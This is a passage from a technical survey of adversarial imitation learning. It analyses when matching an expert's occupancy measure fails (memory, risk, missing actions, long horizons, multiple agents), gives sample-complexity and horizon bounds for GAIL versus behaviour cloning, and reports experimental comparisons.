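Since the environment determines p₀ and P, the learner and expert produce every trajectory with the same probability. They therefore have the same averages, the same variance of the return and the same worst outcomes, and one event is equally likely to follow another under both.

This argument fails if the expert's policy depends on history or the discriminator does not receive actions as input. If the match is only approximate, it also guarantees little about behaviour late in a trajectory. With several agents, even an exact match may not determine what happens when one of them changes its policy.

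### Experts with memory

In an environment with one state and two steps, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) at each step. The expert plays LL or RR with probability 1/2 each. The learner chooses L or R with equal probability, independently at each step. Both play L with probability 1/2 at each step, so their occupancy measures are equal. The number of L moves averages 1 for both, but its variance is 1 for the expert, who plays L either twice or never, and 0.5 for the learner. In half of its episodes, the learner plays LR or RL, which the expert never does.

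No discriminator that looks at one state-action pair at a time can detect this, however large its network. The same can happen in any environment. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory also satisfies the flow equations, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The quotient formula then yields a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves this for infinite state and action spaces too, whenever γ is below 1. The paper also shows that, in a finite environment, the memoryless policy gives positive probability to every finite sequence the original policy can produce. It may also produce others, such as LR.

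The two-step expert is also a mixture that chooses before each episode whether to go left or right throughout. Demonstrations from two people with different habits have this form, as do the mixtures that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns. Collapsing such a mixture into one stationary policy, as Syed and colleagues do, preserves every expected return but can change the trajectories.

In another one-state example from Laroche and colleagues, one action continues the episode and the other ends it. Suppose the expert always continues nine times and then stops. With γ = 0.9, the memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 0.059 at each step. Its episodes last 16.8 steps on average instead of 10, and only about 3% of them last exactly ten steps. The averages differ because, for an expert with memory, a match at one discount factor does not imply a match at another.

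Adding the missing history to the state solves the problem. If the state in the two-step example includes the previous move, the expert is memoryless, and a learner that matches its state-action statistics must repeat its own first move. In many environments, the state already reflects this history. For example, a car that has begun to pass an obstacle on the left is in a different position from one passing on the right. The problem remains when behaviour depends on something the recorded state leaves out, such as the demonstrator's habits or intentions.

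### Matching the expert's risk

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019) want the learner to be no riskier than the expert. They measure risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. If each L move costs 1, then at α = 1/2 the two-step expert has a CVaR of 2 and the independent learner has a CVaR of 1.5.

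Risk-sensitive GAIL looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR is at most the expert's. Since the cost function is unknown, a discriminator is trained to find the one under which the learner's mean cost plus λ times its CVaR exceeds the expert's by the most. A policy's CVaR is the highest expected cost obtainable by reweighting its trajectories with weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. The maximizing choice puts weight 1/α on the worst trajectories. Each reweighting gives a distorted occupancy measure, so each policy has a set of them. In terms of occupancy measures, the method requires every distorted measure of the learner to have a counterpart in the expert's set. When λ = 0, each set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure, and the method reduces to GAIL.

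The method checks only whether the learner's CVaR is higher than the expert's. In the two-step example, the learner's total cost is never more spread out than the expert's, whatever L and R cost, so the method would accept this learner although it behaves differently. Suppose instead that the expert plays LR or RL with equal probability. The expert's cost is then always 1, and the method would detect that the learner's CVaR of 1.5 is too high. But a learner that plays L with a fixed probability cannot correct this for both a cost on L and a cost on R.

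*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* makes the same objection in general. It gives a three-step problem in which every memoryless policy has a return distribution at least 0.5 from the expert's in Wasserstein distance. For the expert who plays LL or RR, with the number of L moves as the return, the closest memoryless policy plays L with probability 0.71 at both steps. Its return distribution is still 0.41 from the expert's, and its average return is 1.41 instead of 1.

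To fix this, the paper lets the action depend on the state, the step and the reward collected so far. A learner that copies the expert's action frequencies given all three has exactly the expert's return distribution. In the two-step example, the reward so far reveals the first move, so the learner can repeat it. Rounding rewards to multiples of θ keeps the policy small enough to store and adds an error of at most Hθ over H steps. However, the main algorithms need to know the reward, a requirement that imitation learning is usually meant to avoid. A version for unknown rewards needs the transition probabilities and an oracle for part of the computation.

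For a memoryless expert, an exact match reproduces the risk, so risk-sensitive GAIL can only help when the match is approximate. Lacotte and colleagues prove that if the occupancy measures may differ by δ in Wasserstein distance, the worst-case gap in CVaR is at least δ/α. Suppose the learner in the load-and-speed problem goes fast with 2% of heavy loads and otherwise copies the expert. If changing the speed counts as a distance of 1, the occupancy measures are 0.01 apart. With a cost of 1 for "heavy and fast", the average cost also differs by only 0.01, but at α = 0.01 the learner's CVaR is 1 and the expert's is 0.

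Their experiments show the same pattern in CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task to which they added random errors in the force. Lower values are better, and each column shows averages for the last 100 policies over ten runs.

| CartPole | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −12 | −2 |
| GAIL | −296 ± 12 | −109 ± 36 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | −319 ± 3 | −208 ± 17 |
| Expert | −333 | −294 |

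GAIL came close to the expert on average but not in its worst episodes, and the risk-sensitive version closed much of that gap. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On Pendulum, no method came near the expert. On Hopper, an earlier risk-averse method, which compares the learner's risk with the expert's mean, scored slightly better on the combined objective, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

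### Demonstrations without actions

A video of a person walking shows positions but not the forces in the joints. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) propose in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, replaces the discriminator D(s, a) by D(s, s′), a function of a state and its successor. The learner then matches the transition occupancy

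ρ(s, s′) = Σₐ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

Several policies can share the same transition occupancy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, not to take the same actions. They do not match states alone, which they warn can fail on cyclic tasks. For example, a robot that circles a track clockwise may spend the same time at each point as one that circles it counterclockwise.

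A cost c(s, s′) has the same expected value as the state-action cost Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) c(s, s′). GAIfO therefore compares the policies only on costs of this form, which cannot distinguish two actions with the same distribution of next states. Suppose the next state in the load-and-speed problem records only that the load has arrived, which happens at either speed. Every policy then matches the expert's transitions, including the one that always chooses the wrong speed.

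Matching transitions determines the policy in the states it visits if, in each of those states, the next-state distributions of the actions are linearly independent, even though a single transition may not reveal the action. Suppose steering left on a slippery floor moves a robot left 90% of the time and right otherwise, and steering right does the opposite. If the robot steers left with probability p, it moves left with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so the frequency of left moves determines p.

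How much a discriminator loses without actions is the subject of Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*. One can split the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over triples (s, a, s′) in two ways, and the environment's P cancels because learner and expert share it. This gives

KL(ρ_π(s, a) ‖ ρ_E(s, a)) = KL(ρ_π(s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(s, s′)) + KL(ρ_π(a | s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(a | s, s′)),

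where the last term is an average over the learner's transitions. It measures how differently the two policies choose among the actions that could explain a transition. If only one action could, the term is zero, and the two objectives are equal. Otherwise, Yang and colleagues add an entropy bonus that lowers an upper bound on the term. When several actions have identical effects, this encourages the learner to spread its choices among them, but it cannot recover which one the expert used.

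Whether real robots satisfy the uniqueness condition is disputed. Yang and colleagues point to robotic hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, use the standard equation of motion

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u,

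where q contains the joint positions, M, C and G describe inertia, velocity-dependent forces and gravity, and u is the control input. Positions, velocities and accelerations determine u, so they conclude that observing transitions is almost as good as observing actions. They describe the earlier condition as too strict, but both papers in fact require a unique action for each feasible transition. The real disagreement is about which systems meet it. The equation gives a unique u only when the state includes velocities, and if several motors can produce the same u, it does not determine their separate commands. A robot hand with redundant actuators, or a video that records only poses, can therefore fall outside the result.

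Missing actions also limit what one can say about the true reward. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization and Distributional Update for Mimicking Observations with Adequate Exploration*, bound the distance between learner and expert over a class of transition rewards. They note that one cannot reasonably connect a true reward on state-action pairs to this class, and leave the problem open. They are right when different actions produce identical next-state distributions. For example, no transition reward can penalize a heavy load at high speed if speed does not affect the next-state distribution.

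When the next-state distributions are linearly independent, however, every state-action reward equals the expected value of some transition reward. On the slippery floor, a reward of 1 for steering left and 0 for steering right is equivalent to 1.125 for moving left and −0.125 for moving right. If steering succeeded only 51% of the time, the equivalent rewards would be 25.5 and −24.5, so a small mismatch in transitions could correspond to a large mismatch in actions.

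### Behaviour late in an episode

Steps from t onwards make up a share γᵗ of the occupancy measure, so with γ = 0.99, everything after the first 500 steps has a weight of about 0.7%. If a learner copies the expert for 500 steps and then fails completely in states the expert reaches only late, its occupancy measure is still within 0.7% of the expert's in total variation. An exact match would rule out this failure for a memoryless expert, because the late states still have positive weight, but a trained discriminator may easily miss such a small difference.

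Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, argue that discounted occupancy matching favours policies that mimic the expert in the short term. It penalizes policies that take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour, even when that behaviour matches the expert's. If the true objective discounts future rewards at the same rate, this is not a fault, because late failures matter little. Often, though, the designer chooses the discount factor γ to make training easier and cares about the thousandth step as much as the first.

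Jarboui and Perchet propose drawing a state-action pair from the discounted distribution, moving forward a random number of steps, and comparing the learner and expert on the pairs they reach. If the extra delay is geometric with the same γ, step t has a weight proportional to (t + 1)γᵗ instead of γᵗ. For γ = 0.99, the share of the total weight on steps after the first 500 rises from 0.7% to 3.9%. Jarboui and Perchet report better performance than standard methods on several simulated control tasks. The weights still fall towards zero, so behaviour late enough in an episode still has little effect on the comparison.

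### Several agents

In a game, each player has its own reward, and other players may still be able to exploit a policy that performs well. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap of a set of policies is the most that any player could gain by such a change. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study learners that imitate an equilibrium, with each player choosing its action independently given the state.

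| What matches | Further condition | Guarantee on the Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| State-action occupancy, exactly | The experts visit every state | 0 |
| State-action occupancy, exactly | Some states remain unvisited | Can be of order 1/(1 − γ) |
| State occupancy, exactly | The experts visit every state | Can be of order 1/(1 − γ) |
| Action probabilities, to within ε | Each expert's policy is best whatever the others do | At most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n players |

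If all players follow the learned policies, an exact match of state-action occupancies guarantees that they earn what the experts earned. The match does not restrict behaviour in states the experts never visited. A single learner in an unchanged environment never reaches those states, but in a game with several players, one player can lead the others into them by departing from its learned policy.

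Suppose one driver never cuts in front of another, because the second would respond by blocking the first permanently. The demonstrations contain no cutting in, so they do not show this response. A policy learned for the second driver may give way instead. If the first driver earns 0 per step by waiting and 1 per step after cutting in successfully, it can then gain γ/(1 − γ) by changing its policy to cut in, or 99 when γ = 0.99.

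A learner that matches states without actions can be far from a Nash equilibrium even if it visits every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which two players earn an average of 2/3 per step by choosing the same action. If they always choose different actions, they spend the same time in each state but earn −1 per step. Either player could gain 5/3 per step on average by switching to the other's action, so the Nash gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ).

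The bound for approximate matches, in the last row of the table, requires a strong condition and is loose. In this bound, ε is the largest error of any player, where a player's error is the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit. With two players and γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1 only if ε is at most 0.000025.

Without the dominance condition, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how much a player's best response can change when the others' policies change by ε. This term can reach its maximum for any positive ε, even in games where the experts visit every state. In their example, player 2's action in one state decides whether player 1 wins or loses. At equilibrium player 1 loses there, so it delays reaching that state for as long as it can, and discounting gives the state very little weight. If a learned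 player 2 errs only in this state, its average error is tiny, but player 1's best response is now to go there immediately.

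## Guarantees with limited networks and finite demonstrations

Matching occupancy measures exactly assumes access to ρ_E and a discriminator that can represent any function. In practice, the learner has a finite sample of the expert's state-action pairs, and the discriminator is a network with a fixed number of weights. Such a network misses some differences between learner and expert, but the same limitation allows a finite sample to be used in place of ρ_E.

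### The distance a network measures

Let 𝒟 be the set of functions that the discriminator network can compute as its weights vary. With ideal training, the network finds

d_𝒟(ρ_π, ρ_E) = sup_{f ∈ 𝒟} ⟨ρ_π − ρ_E, f⟩,

the integral probability metric (IPM) over 𝒟. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, call this the neural net distance. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, apply it to imitation and analyse GAIL as if it minimized this distance. That simplifies matters, since GAIL's classifier has a logistic loss. The sample bound by Arora and colleagues also covers classifier losses, provided that they are bounded, which the logarithm is not when its argument approaches 0. They note that practical training often replaces log x by log(δ + (1 − δ)x) for a small δ.

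An unrestricted classifier would measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the divergence between finite samples can be far from the divergence between the underlying distributions. If states are continuous and the learner's distribution already equals the expert's, two independent samples share no points, so the classifier can output 1 on every state-action pair from the learner and 0 on every pair from the expert. The divergence between the samples is then at its maximum, although the true divergence is 0. Conversely, a distribution that only replays the demonstrations has divergence 0 from the expert sample but maximum divergence from the expert's true distribution.

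Arora and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance has a similar problem. They draw m points from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1/d in each dimension. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the Gaussian is at least 1.1 for any m that grows only polynomially with d. Points from this Gaussian have length about 1, and two independent points are about √2 ≈ 1.4 apart, so a new point has no near neighbour in the sample. Neither effect arises in the load-and-speed problem, because it has only four state-action pairs and their sample frequencies quickly approach the true ones.

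A network with p weights needs far fewer samples. Let Δ bound the values that enter the averages, and let L measure how fast the network's output changes with its weights. For the IPM, Arora and colleagues show that if both samples contain at least

m = c p Δ² log(Lp/ε) / ε²

points, for some universal constant c, then the distance between the samples is within ε of the true distance, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). The proof lays a grid over the space of weights, fine enough that every network computes nearly the same function as some network on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p log(Lp/ε). For any one network, the chance that a sample average is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially in mε²/Δ², so with m of this size all the averages are accurate at once.

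The dimension of the states matters only through p. The demonstrations only have to give accurate averages for the functions in 𝒟, so the size of the policy class does not matter, as Zhang and colleagues stress for generators. For the same reason, the learner can reuse the demonstrations in every round of training.

The sample sizes in the bound are still large. A discriminator with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has p = 12,301 weights and biases. With ε = 0.1, p/ε² is about 1.2 million, before multiplying by the constant and the logarithm.

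The theorem also implies that a learner might reproduce only about p/ε² different situations, up to a logarithmic factor, without any network in 𝒟 separating it from the expert by more than ε. This is because a sample of m points is itself a distribution, and no network in 𝒟 can separate it from the true one by more than ε. More demonstrations do not help, since the limit depends on the network's size. A policy has less freedom than an image generator, because the environment determines much of what it encounters, but the guarantee still does not exclude a learner that has dropped some of the expert's rarer manoeuvres.

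### Covering numbers and correlated demonstrations

The simplest case has N test functions with values between 0 and 1 and m independent demonstrated pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, all N sample averages lie within

√( log(2N/δ) / (2m) )

of the expert's true averages. For the two features "heavy and fast" and "light and fast", 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.047. For a million features it is only 0.094.

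A network class contains infinitely many functions, but many of them are nearly the same. The covering number 𝒩(η) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within η of one of them at every state-action pair. Chen and colleagues, in their 2020 analysis of GAIL, put the covering number of the reward class in the place of N. They use long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones, with n expert trajectories of T steps and rewards of size at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's distance from the expert exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most a constant times

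B √(ζ/(nT)) · [ √log 𝒩(√(ζ/(nT))) + √log(1/δ) ],

plus the error ε left by imperfect training.

The factor ζ corrects for correlation between successive steps. Chen and colleagues assume that the expert's Markov chain is stationary and that its dependence on the past decays exponentially fast. They cut each trajectory into blocks and treat odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. The gaps between blocks of the same parity make them nearly independent. The nT pairs then count as nT/ζ independent ones, where ζ grows only logarithmically with T. An expert whose first action decides the rest of the trajectory violates the assumption, and longer demonstrations from such an expert add little.

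For weighted sums of q fixed features, log 𝒩 is roughly proportional to q. For networks with D layers of width d and weight matrices of norm at most 1, it is roughly proportional to d²D. Chen and colleagues used 500 demonstrations and a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For comparison, they also tested a version that trained only the last layer, which amounts to 512 fixed features. If each trajectory has 1,000 steps, and ζ and all unknown constants are 1, the complexity term is about 0.08 for the fixed features and 8.4 for the full network, where the distance cannot exceed 2.8. The bound is therefore uninformative for the full network, even though that network did slightly better than the fixed features in their experiments. The bound covers every network within the norm limits, and training presumably explores far fewer.

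The theorem also assumes that training comes within ε of the best possible value. The same paper's convergence results, which are for kernel rewards, guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradients are zero. With a neural policy, the value at such a point can be far from the best possible.

### From a small distance to a small return gap

Xu and colleagues continue to the quantity that matters in the end, the difference in return. Their Lemma 2 bounds the true distance using m independent pairs from the expert and m from the learner. If the functions in 𝒟 have absolute value at most Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

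d_𝒟(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ A + 2R̂_E + 2R̂_π + 12Δ √(log(2/δ)/m) + ε̂.

Here A is the smallest distance between samples that any policy in the policy class attains, and ε̂ is the training error. R̂_E and R̂_π are empirical Rademacher complexities, which measure how well functions in 𝒟 fit noise. Each is computed by attaching a random sign, +1 or −1, to each of the m pairs, finding the function in 𝒟 with the largest average of sign times value, and averaging that largest value over all choices of signs. If the network can fit any pattern of signs with values ±Δ, as an unrestricted discriminator can on distinct pairs, the complexity stays at Δ however large m is, so the bound is useless.

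Even for a simple class, with Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the fourth term to 0.1 takes about 53,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues note that their bound needs only state-action pairs, not whole trajectories, and say this is why GAIL works with incomplete demonstrations. This is only a partial explanation, because the lemma requires independent pairs. One run of the expert, stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, gives a single independent draw from ρ_E. Many pairs from a few trajectories are correlated, so a correction like ζ would again be necessary.

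To get from the distance to the return, Xu and colleagues assume that the true reward r is a weighted sum of functions in 𝒟 plus a constant. They define its compatible coefficient as

‖r‖_𝒟 = inf { Σᵢ |cᵢ| : r = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ fᵢ, with every fᵢ in 𝒟 }.

This is the norm that Zhang and colleagues call the variation norm. Theorem 2 bounds the return gap J(π_E) − J(π) by ‖r‖_𝒟/(1 − γ) times the right-hand side of Lemma 2. If γ = 0.99, ‖r‖_𝒟 = 2 and the distance is 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 10, while returns can reach 100.

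The coefficient is the smallest total size of the weights needed to write r as a combination of functions in 𝒟, although Xu and colleagues describe it as the minimum number of functions needed to represent r. Suppose 𝒟 consists of "heavy and fast", "light and fast" and their negatives. The reward 10 · "heavy and fast" uses one function but has coefficient 10. The reward "fast" is the sum of the two features, so its coefficient is 2. If each feature matches within 0.05, "fast" matches within 0.1. Adding "fast" to 𝒟 would lower its coefficient to 1.

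In the running example, the bound for "fast" is somewhat loose. The expert always goes fast with a light load and never with a heavy one, so a learner can only overestimate "heavy and fast" and underestimate "light and fast", and these errors partly cancel. They add up in the wrong-speed cost, which equals "heavy and fast" − "light and fast" + "light". A learner that picks the wrong speed in 10% of the episodes with each load misses each feature by 0.05 and this cost by 0.1. The cost's coefficient is 2 if "light", whose average no policy can change, may replace c₀. If only a constant is allowed, as in the formula, the coefficient is infinite.

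The theorem also needs 𝒟 to contain −f for every f in 𝒟. Xu and colleagues require only that 𝒟 contain the zero function, but their proof doesn't work without this second condition. Suppose 𝒟 contains just 0 and "fast", the expert goes fast half the time, and the learner always does. Their distance is the largest value, over functions in 𝒟, of the expert's average minus the learner's, which here is 0. If the true reward is −1 for going fast, its coefficient is 1, so the theorem would imply no gap in reward, yet the learner earns −1 and the expert −1/2. Adding the negative of "fast" to 𝒟 fixes this.

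### Rewards outside the span

The true reward need not lie in the span of 𝒟. Let g be any function that does, let 𝒟 be closed under negation, and write Δρ = ρ_π − ρ_E. Splitting r into g and r − g gives

(1 − γ) |J(π) − J(π_E)| = |⟨Δρ, r⟩| ≤ |⟨Δρ, g⟩| + |⟨Δρ, r − g⟩|.

The first term on the right is at most ‖g‖_𝒟 · d_𝒟, by the argument for rewards in the span. The second is at most 2‖r − g‖_∞, where ‖r − g‖_∞ is the largest difference between r and g at any state-action pair, because the absolute values of the entries of Δρ sum to at most 2. Hence

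|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ ( ‖g‖_𝒟 · d_𝒟(ρ_π, ρ_E) + 2‖r − g‖_∞ ) / (1 − γ).

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for limits of functions in the span, and one may again choose the g that makes it tightest. A closer approximation to r often needs a larger coefficient, which magnifies the effect of any distance that remains after training.

Enlarging 𝒟 reduces the approximation error and the coefficients, but it makes d_𝒟 harder to estimate. A variant of the load problem shows both effects. The load's weight z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the cost function is z for going fast and 0 for going slow. The class 𝒟 contains every function that is 0 for going slow and, for going fast, takes a constant value between −1 and 1 on each of k equal intervals of weight.

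Let g replace z with the midpoint of its interval. Then g or its negative belongs to 𝒟, so the coefficient is at most 1, and the approximation error is 1/(2k). With m independent demonstrations, the average distance between the sample and ρ_E is at most √(k/m). The learner can choose the expert's policy, so the policy closest to the sample is at most twice as far from the expert as the sample is. The average gap in return is therefore at most 2√(k/m) + 1/k.

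| Intervals k | Bound with 1,000 demonstrations | Bound with 1,000,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Expected costs in this problem lie between 0 and 1/2, so a bound above 0.5 gives no information. With 1,000 demonstrations, only the class with ten intervals gives a useful guarantee. With a million, the class with 100 intervals gives the best guarantee, and the finest class again gives a worse one. The best number of intervals, k, grows like the cube root of the number of demonstrations, m.

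The designer cannot carry out this calculation for a real task, because it requires knowing how well the class approximates an unknown reward. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both recommend a class that is neither too simple nor too rich, but their theorems do not specify how rich it should be. The choice of activation function can also matter when the weights are bounded. Rectified neurons can still approximate a continuous reward closely, though with larger coefficients, whereas Zhang and colleagues note that sigmoid or tanh neurons can leave an error that no coefficients remove. In practice, Xu and colleagues saw little effect from removing layers and controlled the discriminator with a gradient penalty instead.

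### Linear and quadratic dependence on the horizon

The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, the number of steps that matter. Adversarial imitation is reputed to lose return only in proportion to the horizon, while behavioural cloning can lose in proportion to its square. Swamy and colleagues prove the linear bound for undiscounted episodes of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1. The proof has three steps. Let U(π, f) be the learner's average of f per step minus the expert's, and let the discriminator's class contain f/2 for every f in a reward class that includes r and is closed under negation.

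1. Training stops at a policy π and a function f̂ such that neither player can improve U by more than ε/2. The policy player could switch to the expert's policy, for which U is 0, so U(π, f̂) ≤ ε/2.
2. The discriminator cannot raise U by more than ε/2 either, so U(π, f) ≤ ε for every f in its class.
3. The function −r/2 is in the class. Therefore J(π_E) − J(π) = 2T · U(π, −r/2) ≤ 2Tε.

For cloning, the corresponding bound is of order εT², where ε now measures errors in the states that the expert visits. The earlier example of a learner that gets stuck in a bad state after a wrong first action attains both rates. Suppose that T = 100, the first action is wrong with probability 0.1, and the bad state adds a loss of 1 per step. The learner's error averaged over the expert's 100 states is 0.001, so εT² is 10, which is about the actual loss. For matching, the discriminator receives the learner's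 own trajectories, which are in the bad state about 10% of the time, so ε is 0.1 and εT is also 10. The extra factor of T in the cloning bound here only converts error averaged over the expert's states into error measured on the learner's trajectories.

Xu and colleagues make the conversion explicit in the discounted setting. If a policy's action probabilities differ from the expert's by an average total variation distance of κ in the expert's states, then the two occupancy measures differ by at most κ/(1 − γ). Each wrong action diverts some probability to other states, and in the worst case that probability never returns. Converting this bound into a bound on the difference in return multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ). The bound for GAIL starts from the difference between occupancy measures, so it includes only the second factor.

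They state the cloning bound as 2√2 · R_max √ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence and R_max is the largest reward, and they call it tight up to a constant. Their example doesn't show that it is tight. For γ = 0.99, the example's return gap is 9.9, while the bound is about 297, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 200. The example does show that the gap can grow like ε/(1 − γ)², with ε in place of √ε.

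For deterministic policies, Xu and colleagues bound the cloning gap by a multiple of H²/m, while their bound for GAIL is a multiple of H/√m, where m is the number of expert state-action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ). Guaranteeing a gap of at most αH, a fraction α of the scale of returns, therefore takes about H/α pairs for cloning and 1/α² for GAIL. With H = 100 and all constants set to 1, a tolerance of 10% requires 1,000 pairs for cloning and 100 for GAIL, but a tolerance of 0.1% requires 100,000 for cloning and a million for GAIL. Matching therefore has the advantage on long tasks when data are limited and moderate accuracy is enough.

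Getting a small matching error can be hard. If one mistake ruins the rest of an episode and the learner errs with a small probability κ at every step, it loses about κT²/2, and its average mismatch per step is κT/2. To keep the mismatch at a fixed ε, κ must shrink like 1/T. Swamy and colleagues reach the same conclusion and say that reward matching is no "silver bullet" for such tasks. They also point out how large the search can be. In a tree where each of 4 actions leads to a new state, a matching learner must choose among 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) trajectories of 20 steps, while a cloning learner makes 20 separate choices among 4 actions.

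### Cloning with whole trajectories

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse whole trajectories instead of single steps and show that the quadratic bound for cloning is often too pessimistic. The argument is simplest when the expert and all policies in a finite class Π are deterministic and Π contains the expert. If a policy would depart from the expert somewhere along a trajectory with probability q, it agrees with n demonstrated trajectories with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π that fits all n trajectories has q ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. Such a policy produces the same trajectory as the expert until it first departs, so it loses at most R · q on average if total rewards lie between 0 and R.

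With 1,000 policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1% of R, regardless of episode length. If the reward per step can be as high as 1, then R equals the number of steps T, and the bound grows linearly with T, like the bound for matching. Foster and colleagues obtain such results for general policy classes by training with the logarithmic loss.

The result depends on parameter sharing, where one set of weights determines the policy at all steps. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is a sum of T terms, and the quadratic dependence returns. Neural policies usually share weights across steps, so for deterministic experts with complete demonstrations, much of the supposed advantage of adversarial imitation disappears. The argument does not apply when the demonstrations are isolated state-action pairs.

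Stochastic experts are probably the more relevant case, since human demonstrators rarely act the same way twice. For these experts, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. It becomes linear again under a condition similar to recoverability, which limits how much harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, an expert driver can easily recover from drifting slightly out of lane, but not from driving off a cliff. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, online methods, which query the expert in states the learner has reached, cannot improve on cloning. GAIL never queries the expert but can run its own policy without limit, so this result does not settle how it compares with cloning.

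Experiments differ on whether cloning gets worse as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues cloned experts on a simulated walking task and an Atari game at several episode lengths, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of length. The gap between the learner and the expert did not grow with the horizon, and in the game it shrank slightly. Xu and colleagues gave each method only three expert trajectories on three simulated locomotion tasks. Cloning fell behind GAIL as they raised γ, though cloning was competitive when demonstrations were plentiful. The results are compatible, because a bound proportional to log|Π|/n gives no useful guarantee when n is 3.

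## Experiments on feature choice, discriminators and divergences

Most experiments on adversarial imitation compare complete algorithms, which may differ in their class of cost functions, discriminator loss, discriminator regularization and policy update method. A higher score therefore seldom has a single explanation. A few comparisons hold most of these factors fixed, and others include enough detail to rule out some explanations.

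### Linear costs with suitable features

Shortly before GAIL, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, trained neural policies against linear cost classes. Their method needs no trained discriminator because, for linear costs with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the least favourable w is the unit vector along the feature gap μ_π − μ_E, which the algorithm computes from sample averages. It then updates the policy with TRPO, which GAIL also uses and which limits how far each update changes the policy. The algorithm uses trajectories it has already collected to estimate the discounted features that follow each visited state-action pair. These estimates predict how a candidate policy would shift the averages, so the algorithm can recompute w during a policy update without running the environment again. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as for ordinary TRPO with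 a known cost.

| Task | Basis functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64-by-64 gridworld | One indicator for each region with its own cost | At least 98% of the performance of Syed and colleagues' linear program |
| Navigation in a plane | Those of CIOC, an earlier method that needs a model of the environment | No excess cost over the expert |
| Catching and avoiding moving targets | Control effort and contact with targets | Almost no excess cost |
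| Highway driving | Quadratic features adapted from earlier work with CIOC | Average speeds 7% to 26% below the human drivers' |

In the gridworld and the target task, the true cost was a weighted sum of the basis functions, so accurate feature matching guaranteed a good score. The results show that a local search can find such a match when the features are right. The highway results are less clear. The evasive human driver averaged 149.5 km/h and the learner 110.4, while CIOC, which received the full state and a model of the environment, averaged 150.1. Ho, Gupta and Ermon write that their policies resembled the demonstrations both qualitatively and quantitatively, which overstates the match for this driving style. Their learner received only simulated range-sensor readings and the car's own motion, so the gap may come from missing information as well as from the features or the search.

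The target task also shows how much the optimizer matters. With the same basis functions, demonstrations and number of rollouts, a version of the algorithm with an ordinary policy gradient improved over 100 iterations but stayed far behind the TRPO version. Someone who had tried only the ordinary policy gradient could easily have blamed the features for the poor results.

### GAIL against linear costs

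Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two linear methods on nine simulated control tasks: feature expectation matching (FEM), which uses weights with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), which uses Syed and Schapire's one-sided class. They trained an expert on each task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. All three methods used TRPO, the same policy network and the same amount of interaction with the environment. With four demonstrations on a locomotion task, a learner had about 200 expert pairs and collected 25 million of its own.

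The table gives average returns, where higher is better. The number after each task is the number of expert trajectories.

| Task | Random policy | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
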